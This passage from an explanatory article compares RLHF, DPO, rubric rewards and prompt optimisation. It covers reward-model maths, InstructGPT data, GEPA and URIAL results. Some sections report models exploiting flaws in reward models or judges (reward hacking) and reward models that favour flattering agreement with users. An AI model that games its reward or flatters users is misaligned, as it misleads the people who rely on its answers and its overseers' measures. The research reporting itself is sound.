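P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

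If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%.

The reward model is itself a language model, with a new last layer that gives one number for a prompt and an answer. For each pair that people have compared, training adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other answer, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the weights is nearly three times as strong.

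The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 8.5 from such a model therefore means nothing by itself, and ENWAR's threshold would not mark a fixed level of quality. A team could instead pick one answer that is just good enough and accept only answers with a higher reward. A written rubric doesn't need this step, because its scale has a fixed top and bottom.

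### InstructGPT

The classic example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they trained it, and OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT later that year. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. The training had the three stages already described, with these amounts of data:

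1. Fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, with good answers that the contractors had written.
2. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model had roughly 200,000 pairs to learn from at the very least.
3. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts, with no human judgements at all.

Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, so they contain less information than the same number of pairs from different prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from each prompt into the same training step.

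Two contractors agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. To test how well a reward model predicts the choices of new people, the researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, and 72.4% of the choices of contractors they had learned from. Both figures are close to the rate at which two contractors agree, but a model could score higher than that. If each person's choice is partly random, a model that always picked the more popular answer would match one contractor more often than two contractors match each other. With 72.6% agreement, it could be right up to 84% of the time.

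Contractors still preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In 71% of comparisons, they also preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt.

### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

The third stage has a precise goal. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability of answer y before this stage and p(y) its probability during training. RLHF looks for the p that maximises

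Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / p₀(y) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the same measure of shift that the previous section used for picking the best of n answers. The number β is the penalty, in points of reward, for each nat of divergence. If β were zero, the model would do best by always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if it scored well only because of a flaw in the reward model. The penalty is meant to limit this kind of over-optimisation.

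No computer can sum over every possible answer, so the software works with samples. It draws an answer, computes its reward, and subtracts β · ln(p(y)/p₀(y)). An algorithm then changes the weights slightly, so that answers that score higher than expected become more probable and the others less probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each change. The reward model gives one number for the whole answer, so the algorithm needs many samples to determine which words helped.

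Although training takes many steps, a formula gives the distribution it is aiming for:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why p\* is the best choice, put p₀(y) = Z · p\*(y) · e^(−r(y)/β) into the objective. The rewards cancel, which leaves

β · ln Z − β · Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / p\*(y) )

Training can't change the first term. The sum in the second term is the divergence of p from p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So the objective is highest when p equals p\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that take many steps before they receive a reward.

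*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, and the reward acts as evidence that raises or lowers them. The odds of one answer against another change by a factor of e^(difference in reward / β). With β at 1, a four-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by about 55, but an answer that started with a probability of one in a billion will still almost never appear.

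### Three operations on the same model

An invented example shows how resampling, RLHF and prompt revision differ. A model can give only three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 5, 8 and 9.

| | Answer worth 5 | Answer worth 8 | Answer worth 9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.95 |
| Resampling until a score exceeds 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.00 |
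| RLHF, β = 5 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 6.43 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 8.07 |
| RLHF, β = 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 8.97 |
| Revised prompt, if the edit helps | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 8.30 |
| Revised prompt, if the edit backfires | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 5.62 |

Resampling means asking the same model the same question until an answer passes. If the scores are accurate, this always ends with the third answer. It takes 20 draws on average, because the model gives that answer one time in 20. With a cap of 20 draws, resampling would fail 36% of the time. Resampling doesn't improve the model, so the next question of this kind needs another 20 draws and 20 scores on average.

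RLHF with β at 1 multiplies the three answers' probabilities by e⁵, e⁸ and e⁹, then rescales them. The second answer becomes the most common because its higher starting probability outweighs the third answer's extra point of reward. RLHF has no threshold, and 68% of this model's answers would fall below a threshold of 8.5. Lowering β to 0.2 gives a result close to that of resampling and avoids the repeated draws, but any error in the reward then affects the log-odds five times as much.

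The two methods therefore have different goals. Resampling does poorly on the RLHF objective with β at 1. It gets a reward of 9 but loses ln 20, or about 3, for moving so far from the starting model. Its final score of 6.00 is barely above the 5.95 for leaving the model unchanged, while RLHF scores 7.13. Someone who needs one excellent report and can check each draft will still prefer resampling.

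The last two rows are guesses. No formula predicts the new probabilities from the old ones and the rewards, because the new probabilities depend on how the model processes the edited text. An edit may also lead to a fourth answer that the model almost never gave before, and its reward might be 10 or 2. The only way to find out is to run the new prompt and score the answers.

### How current training differs

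InstructGPT's recipe is now only part of what laboratories do to a model after its initial training. Many have simplified it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO turns the formula for p\* around:

r(y) = β · ln( p\*(y) / p₀(y) ) + β · ln Z

In the example with β at 1, the logarithms for the three answers are −2.13, 0.87 and 1.87. Adding ln Z, which is 7.13, recovers the rewards 5, 8 and 9. A trained model therefore contains an implied reward for each answer, up to a constant that cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO puts this implied reward into the loss for comparisons and adjusts the language model directly. Lambert recommends starting with DPO because it is simple, although reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better.

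The amount of data has grown too. According to Lambert, the open model Tülu 3 used about a million examples of instructions with answers and a million preference pairs. Its third stage used about 10,000 prompts with answers that software can check, such as maths problems. DeepSeek then ran this kind of training at a much larger scale for its reasoning model R1. Several laboratories now train specialist models and have one final model learn from all of them. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

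Models have also replaced many of the human judges. According to Fireworks AI, which runs a platform for training models, DeepSeek trained V4 without the usual reward model on tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model being trained acts as the judge, and it learns to judge as well as to answer. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, says this approach needs fewer human labels but still depends on rubric-based evaluation data. In this respect, current training is closer to priming than InstructGPT's training was.

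### Side by side

The table compares priming as ENWAR used it with RLHF as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT.

| | Priming | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores | An expert scores every answer | Contractors rank a sample, then a reward model scores the rest |
| What is learned | Wording that works, which the expert writes down | A reward model, then a new set of weights |
| What changes | The context | The weights |
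| Human judgements | About 40 scores | Rankings for 33,000 prompts, after written answers for the first stage |
| Answers nobody has rated | They have no score | The reward model scores them, with errors |
| How long it lasts | As long as software supplies the text | As long as someone uses those weights |
| Cost per use | The model reads the saved text each time | Nothing extra |
| Inspection | Anyone can read the rubric and the prompt | People have to infer the effects from tests |
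| Reversal | Delete a sentence | Return to the old weights or train again |

OpenAI paid for a great many rankings because the reward model had to work on prompts that no contractor had seen. ENWAR needed only a few scores from its expert, but those scores apply only to the answers that the expert read. If the expert leaves, a replacement must learn to apply the rubric in the same way before continuing the loop.

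A model trained with RLHF needs less computation per use than a primed one, which matters once a system is busy. If the saved priming text has 1,000 tokens and each case has 200, the primed model processes six times as many tokens as a model that needs none. Caching can avoid most of the repeated calculation, and for a hospital that writes 30 letters a day the difference would hardly matter. ENWAR handles more than three cases a second, so its operators have a reason to keep the priming text short.

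Ouyang and colleagues also found that changing the weights through RLHF made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF training greatly reduced these declines.

RLHF is harder to undo than priming only when someone wants to remove one effect and keep the rest. A team that kept a copy of the old weights can easily restore them, but that removes everything the training achieved. If a primed model's reports are too long, an operator can cut the responsible sentence from the prompt and see the result on the next case, though the shorter prompt still needs a new test.

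### Whether priming is a kind of RLHF

Priming uses human feedback and a reward, but the reward is not learned and no algorithm updates the model's weights. There is a case for calling it RLHF anyway, although these are large omissions.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that determines what a system does. A language model's policy is the distribution p(y | c, w), and changing either c or w alters it, so one could say that the ENWAR expert is searching for a better policy by hand. The lack of a reward model doesn't settle whether this counts as RLHF, since DPO also works without one and Lambert still treats DPO as a way to solve the RLHF problem.

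The problem with this argument is that the reward doesn't guide the expert's search. In the published ENWAR session, the comments determined each edit, and the score determined only whether to stop. The scores probably did little to improve the answers, as the experiments by Kwon and colleagues suggested. In RLHF, by contrast, a contractor may have excellent reasons for a ranking, but the language model receives only the reward and would have no training signal without it.

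Priming also has no equivalent of β. The expert can move the model as far from its starting behaviour as a prompt allows, and has no measure of how far it has moved.

Priming isn't RLHF, though Nazar and colleagues' phrase "inspired by RLHF" is fair if it refers to a person scoring answers in a loop. "Expert-guided prompt revision" would be a plainer name and wouldn't lead readers to expect a trained model at the end.

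### Fixed rubrics that train weights

ENWAR uses a written rubric and changes the prompt, while InstructGPT uses a learned reward and changes the weights. A written rubric can also be combined with changes to the weights, or a learned reward with changes to the prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model to choose the few-shot prompt for their GPT-3 baseline. Two of the researchers spent an hour each trying out prompts and submitted their two best. The team chose the one whose answers got the highest average score from the reward model on a set of validation prompts. This selection didn't change any weights or require a person to score the answers.

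The remaining combination trains the model's weights on scores from a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, show that this needs no new theory, because the rubric's score replaces r(y) in the RLHF objective and the penalty for drifting is unchanged. They distinguish methods that apply the same principles to every prompt from methods that write separate criteria for each one. ENWAR's rubric belongs to the first group, although it covers only one kind of report.

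*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For the separate rubrics, a model turned a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and warnings about likely mistakes 0.9. The reward was the total weight of the criteria an answer met, divided by the weight of all the criteria. Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini scored them, and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring answers more probable.

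One rubric was for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with too much acid in the blood. It had two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one warning, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that got everything right except the dose would still earn 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. This can be less of a problem for reinforcement learning than for a threshold, because the correct answer only has to score higher than the wrong one. The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and having it choose one overall score, which worked better than the fixed sum.

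A smaller experiment used 3,500 health questions from HealthBench, for which physicians had already written rubrics. The scores are percentages on 1,000 other HealthBench questions.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
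| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a written rubric clearly worked better than asking it for a score alone. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from a reference answer, so an expert may save time by writing one good answer instead of a list of criteria.

Part of the gain may be specific to the judge, because GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, scored the answers in both training and the main test. The larger experiment offers some evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, results were up to 7% better after training with rubrics than after training on scores alone.

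In the larger experiment, using the same list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, for every question did worse than using separate rubrics. This suggests that a single rubric may work poorly for a general assistant. The result is less relevant to ENWAR, whose rubric can include the beam, the blockage and the handover because every report needs them.

### One rubric tool, two uses

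In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present software for scoring answers with rubrics, and use it both to revise a prompt and to train a model's weights. The criteria stay fixed in both cases, but the tasks differ, so the results don't show whether revising the prompt or training the weights works better.

In a test of prompt revision, Llama 3.1 8B wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers. A model judge scored the reviews on ten yes-or-no criteria, and a model then used the failed criteria to rewrite the instructions. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews averaged 0.47 out of 1. A single revision raised this to 0.85, about the same as the 0.82 for an expert's instructions. When another judge scored newly written reviews, the gain was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74, and the expert's instructions did slightly better at 0.78. This method is close to priming, except that models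 did the judging and rewriting.

For the training experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch used 402 prompts with complicated instructions, each with an average of about seven criteria that experts had checked. They trained Qwen3-4B on four fifths of the prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and kept the other 81 for validation. The number of validation answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The answers also became a third shorter, so the model didn't get its higher scores by writing more.

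The evidence for this gain is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. They measured the model at ten points during training and reported the best one, using the same 81 prompts to choose it and to score it, so the winner's curse applies here too. They also had both versions of the model write new answers for a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The average score rose by only 0.023, which could easily be chance.

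An expert can write the rubric for this kind of training, but a model has to apply it, because training needs far more scores than a person can realistically give. The run had 50 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt, for a total of about 12,800 answers. Scoring them with a model judge cost about $12. At a dollar per answer, human experts would have cost about a thousand times as much and taken months.

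### Fitting the rubric's weights and training on comments

A rubric can also be partly learned. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a long public document on how they should behave. They turned it into 329 criteria and used 89 in their experiments. A model scored answers on each criterion and also ranked the answers. The researchers then worked out the weight each criterion needed for the total scores to reproduce the rankings. The result is a reward model that people can read as a list of weighted criteria.

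This made it possible to find a fault before training. The fitted numbers rewarded flattering agreement with the user. Gaebler and colleagues replaced that reward with a penalty, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and fine-tuned a model on those answers. The new model's answers depended much less on the user's stated opinion, even on topics outside the training data. An ordinary reward model would have spread the same preference over billions of weights, so nobody could have removed it by changing one number.

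Written comments can also be used to train a model's weights. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people commented on a model's first answer, and the model wrote several revisions. Software chose the revision that followed the comment best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the chosen revisions. The method depends on the model being able to use a comment. When the task was to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 followed the feedback correctly 38.5% of the time, and the smaller versions did so less than 9% of the time.

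A priming team could collect its accepted answers in the same way and later use them for fine-tuning. Ten sessions would supply only about ten answers, far fewer than usual, but the team would also have a tested rubric and 40 expert scores. It could use those scores to check whether a model judge's scores match the expert's before using the judge to score thousands of answers in training.

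## Experiments that compare changing the prompt with changing the weights

No published study appears to have compared expert priming to a threshold with RLHF on the same task. OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with few-shot GPT-3 comes close, but no expert scored answers to improve the GPT-3 prompt. The other evidence comes from similar methods, in which a model rather than an expert revises the prompt, or the prompt uses a few fixed examples and is never revised. These comparisons also often use training other than RLHF. Their results conflict, partly because of simple differences such as how long the training ran.

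### How GEPA revises a prompt

The best-known result in favour of prompts comes from GEPA, the automatic optimiser. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a search that begins with one simple prompt in a pool and two sets of tasks, one for feedback and one for validation. It repeats five steps:

1. Select a prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a few feedback tasks. Record the model's reasoning, the scores and any text that the scoring produced, such as an error message or a list of failed criteria.
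3. Reflect: a language model reads these records and works out which parts of the prompt led to the failures.
4. Edit: that model writes a new prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it scores higher than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on all the validation tasks. Otherwise discard it.

When the budget of trial runs is spent, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation tasks.

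GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on some. It then picks one at random to revise, favouring prompts that lead on many tasks. A prompt that averages 60% can survive beside one that averages 70% if it solves a task the other can't. On four tasks, this rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with about 6 when the search always revised the best prompt.

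Steps 2 to 4 resemble a round of priming in which a model replaces the expert. Unlike priming, GEPA keeps several prompts at once, tests each accepted edit on other tasks and has no threshold. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people's written explanations of their ratings could also serve as feedback, but they didn't use any in their comparison.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above their average more likely. Each benchmark's own metric was used to score the answers, rather than a reward model trained on human preferences, so this was not RLHF. The table gives scores for Qwen3 8B on held-out questions. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs on each task.

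| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
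| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |

GEPA's advantage over GRPO averaged about 6 points and reached 19 on HotpotQA (20% in the paper's abstract). GRPO won by 6 points on AIME-2025, but that is only about two of the test's 30 problems. GEPA and GRPO nearly tied on LiveBench-Math, and on IFBench GRPO did slightly worse than no training.

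The abstract also reports up to 35 times fewer trial runs. This matches IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. But the search continued to 3,593 runs, since nobody could have known at 678 that it wouldn't find a better prompt. Counting whole searches, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer runs than GRPO. Most of GEPA's runs went into validation, and it needed only 79 to 737 feedback runs to reach its best prompt. That is still 2 to 18 times the number of answers the ENWAR experts scored.

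The starting prompts left a lot of room for improvement. On HotpotQA, the system searches for documents twice, and the original instruction for the second search only named its inputs and output. GEPA's version adds that the query should target what the first search missed. For example, if a summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. GRPO had to learn the same behaviour from scores alone.

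Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA for GRPO, but they report a similar result when GRPO could change all the weights, so LoRA probably doesn't explain GEPA's lead.

### Longer training and a combination of both

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that included two of GEPA's creators, says that optimising the prompt alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. The team trained Qwen3 models for up to 1,500 steps, or until performance stopped improving, on predicting the output of code, on maths and on a hard version of HoVer. They also tried alternating between GEPA and reinforcement learning.

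The combination did best on all three tasks. On the hard version of HoVer, a curve fitted to the results levels off at 25.0% for the combination and 17.3% for reinforcement learning alone. The combination also reached reinforcement learning's best score in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps.

Tiwari and colleagues then tested the two parts of the combined system separately. On HoVer, the revised prompts with the original weights scored 10.6%, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, and the two together scored 21.2%. On maths, nearly all of the gain, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights. The prompts and weights had developed together, so each might do worse by itself than if the researchers had optimised it alone. Still, the HoVer result suggests that the two can help in different ways, and a team that can train a model can use both.

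### Story writing and research plans

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) is the work most similar to expert priming, but it reports a much worse result for prompts. It studied two tasks with no single right answer. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for research proposals in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed critique of each answer and scoring it from 0 to 100.

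Training the weights on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 scored answers, raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton call this gain the performance gap and measure other methods by how much of it they recover. GEPA-style prompt optimisation, using hundreds to thousands of expert evaluations, recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans, or about 4.5 points.

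In their main experiments, they instead used the expert's feedback to improve a cheaper judge, and used that judge to train the writing model's weights. The judge and the writing model were based on the same model. They improved the judge by changing its prompt in some runs and by fine-tuning it in others. The second column of the table shows which parts changed.

| Method | What changes | Stories | Research plans |
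|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | Writer's prompt | 0% | 25% |
| Training with an unimproved judge | Writer's weights | 8% | 39% |
| Training with a judge given a rubric | Writer's weights, judge's prompt | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Training with a fine-tuned judge | Writer's weights, judge's weights | 80–100% | 100% |

The 35% therefore measures how far training got when prompts were the only way to improve the judge, not what a better prompt can do for a writer. For the plans, a rubric didn't beat the judge's original prompt.

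Giving the judge a few of the expert's graded answers generally worked worse than giving it a rubric, because the writer learned to exploit the judge sooner. The exception was using a separate set of examples for each story topic, which recovered about 35% with around 5,000 expert evaluations. Written critiques also helped in fine-tuning. A judge fine-tuned only on the expert's scores became exploitable within 200 training steps every time, while judges that learned from the critiques were much harder to exploit.

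Ye and Benton conclude that the best performance requires changing the weights. They tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and used a model as the expert, which may be more consistent than a person. But the expert's critiques were detailed, and the search could use far more of them than a priming session provides, so its score of zero for stories is a bad sign for priming on that kind of task.

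### Three examples instead of alignment training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a prompt can replace the training that turns a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, into an assistant. Its method, URIAL, puts a prompt of about 1,000 tokens in front of each question, made up of general instructions and three carefully styled examples. Each example answer opens by engaging with the question, usually gives a numbered list, and ends with a summary.

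GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored answers to 1,000 requests on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety, using a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Without examples | With URIAL | Version with trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (fine-tuning) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

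Three examples in the prompt matched or beat alignment training for two of the three models. To find out why, Lin and colleagues had a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF write answers, and checked at each token what the base model would have written next. The RLHF model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", and parts of safety disclaimers.

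This test favoured examples, because the requests mostly needed an answer in a pleasant format. Lin and colleagues advise against replacing training everywhere, and say that coding, maths and interactive agents may still need training.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) later reported less favourable results for URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10. GPT-4's base model with URIAL got 7.96 on the first question and 5.04 on the follow-up, while the fully trained GPT-4 got 8.96 and 9.03. Every other base model compared also had a lower average with URIAL than its trained version.

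URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, which explains part of the drop. Adding three two-turn conversations to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, but the trained version scored 7.73.

Vendors had trained on far more data than fits in a prompt, so Zhao and colleagues also compared the two methods on the same examples. They put 3 to about 250 examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned on 3 to 4,000. On first questions, the two methods did about equally well with Mistral 7B up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better beyond that. With Llama 3.1 8B, putting examples in the prompt worked better from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning was better for both models. The examples contained only single questions, and adding more of them to the prompt eventually lowered the follow-up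 score below that of the base model with no examples.

The quality of the example answers mattered much more in these experiments than in the classification tasks where random labels hardly lowered accuracy. Pairing each question in a six-example prompt with the answer to a different question cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13.

Teams that prime a model usually start with one that has already had alignment training, so they can't expect a gain like the one from 2.90 to 4.33.

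### Checkable and subjective tasks

The disagreement may arise because prompts work when software can check the answer but fail when quality is a matter of judgement. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation some support. It studies sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, in personal advice, such as whether a busy researcher can have AI write their conference reviews. Its method has the model list other people the decision affects and judge which answers each of them would accept. It then uses a variant of DPO to train the weights to prefer answers acceptable to everyone.

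On general questions, models endorsed the user's actions more often than human advisers did. Training reduced this gap from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points, averaged over four models. In earlier work cited by the paper, system prompts only partly reduced this kind of sycophancy.

Other results don't fit this pattern. Changing the weights worked better than changing the prompt on competition maths, although it is easy to check, in both GEPA's AIME test and the experiments by Tiwari and colleagues. Prompts recovered a quarter of the gap on research plans, which are hard to check. Revised instructions also improved the peer reviews in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, even according to a second judge.

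It may matter more whether someone can express what the answers lack as an instruction the model can follow, such as "search for what the first query missed". The stand-in expert for the stories disliked clichés and explicit philosophical musings, but a small model told to "avoid clichés" may still not recognise one. The beam and handover decision missing from ENWAR's answers are closer to the search example.

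### Model strength

A stronger model should follow a revised prompt better, and there is some support for this. GEPA raised the average score on its six tasks by 12.2 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 9.6 for Qwen3 8B. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) calculates from the original results that an optional step, which merges two lines of revised prompts, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 1.14 points and lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.45. In Ye and Benton's experiments, Haiku gained from prompt optimisation and Qwen didn't, but the two models had different tasks, which may explain the difference.

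A strong model also has less to gain from a better prompt, since it may already do what the better prompt's instructions describe. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) tested five newer models, including one with 120 billion weights, on seven benchmarks. GEPA's average was 59.93, compared with 58.98 without optimisation. The paper's own optimiser reached 63.52, so there were better prompts that GEPA didn't find within the budget.

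Model strength alone therefore can't explain the disagreement. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat reinforcement learning by 19 points on HotpotQA, but prompt optimisation did not improve stories.

### The size of the feedback budget

Prompts tend to compare best with fine-tuning when there is little data. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) compared prompt optimisers with DPO using at most 150 training questions per task, plus up to 300 for validation. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five benchmarks, for ten comparisons in total.

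| Method | Comparisons with a gain over the start | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | – | 19.41 | 41.38 |
| DPO | 3 of 10 | 21.01 | 39.99 |
| GEPA | 5 of 10 | 21.29 | 43.02 |
| Zhou and Cheng's best version | 10 of 10 | 22.80 | 45.68 |

DPO used only four of the model's own answers to each training question, far fewer than developers normally use. Zhou and Cheng also note that the methods didn't use equal resources. GEPA itself beat DPO in only five of the ten comparisons, losing four and tying one.

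Prompt optimisation can also do badly with very little data. *MAGE* (2026) gave the prompt optimiser GEPA 30 training examples for a maths task. A few similar failures dominated the feedback and pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy. The resulting prompt scored 34.0% on held-out problems, while an unoptimised instruction to reason step by step scored 70.0%.

Noise makes a small budget worse. *p1* (2026) reports that the success of prompt optimisation depends on how the reward varies. A search can only pick the better of two prompts if the difference between them stands out from the random variation in scores. Ye and Benton's stand-in expert gave the same story scores with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. With a standard deviation s of 4.5 and a true difference d of 2 points between two prompts, the number of scored stories needed per prompt for the usual 95% standard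 is

n = 2 · (1.96 · s / d)² ≈ 39

This number accounts only for noise in grading. Stories written from the same prompt also vary in quality, which raises it. Comparing two prompts would therefore take about 78 scores, nearly twice as many as the ENWAR experts gave in all ten sessions. An expert can see at once that an answer names no beam, which makes many comparisons unnecessary, but small differences in quality require repeated scoring.

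Training benefits more from a large budget than changing the prompt does. The GEPA paper gave GRPO 24,000 trial runs, while Ye and Benton's training on expert scores used up to about 100,000 and recovered the whole gap by definition. The two papers may disagree partly because the GEPA paper stopped training much earlier.

### Whether the model already had the ability

Many of the gains from prompts came from abilities the model already had. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the improvement came from telling the model how to write its answers, for example as exact values instead of decimals, so that answers that had nearly matched now did. Zhao and colleagues found something similar with URIAL. Without any examples, the base Mistral 7B model scored 6.61 on first questions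 when they always took its most probable token and penalised repetition. URIAL raised this only to 7.00.

This explanation fits most of the results above. Llama 2 already had the knowledge for its answers but needed a style for them. On HotpotQA, Qwen could write search queries but had no instructions on what the second query was for. The model in Tiwari and colleagues' maths experiment gained little from prompts, though they attribute this to its weak instruction-following, which would limit the effect of any prompt.

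A prompt can help even with a task that the model almost always fails. Tiwari and colleagues tried a puzzle in which the model had to find a path through a network. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps, because there were hardly any successes to reinforce. When they added prompt revision, the score began to rise around step 50. The feedback showed where each path went wrong, so the prompts could improve before the model had solved many puzzles.

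A good prompt may also exist even when a search fails to find it. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 9 billion weights to write prompts for another model, whose weights stayed fixed. On a set of puzzles, the fixed model scored 51.6% with these prompts and 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger general model. The trained model's prompts also beat GEPA's on the puzzles and on a set of hard reasoning problems, so GEPA had missed better prompts for the same model on both. On planning, GEPA's prompts did better, scoring 50.8% to the trained model's 46.6%.

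The same could be true of Ye and Benton's stories. One kind of automatic search found nothing useful, but this doesn't show that only new weights would help. A novelist who read a few dozen of the stories might write a prompt that the search missed. Nobody appears to have tried this.
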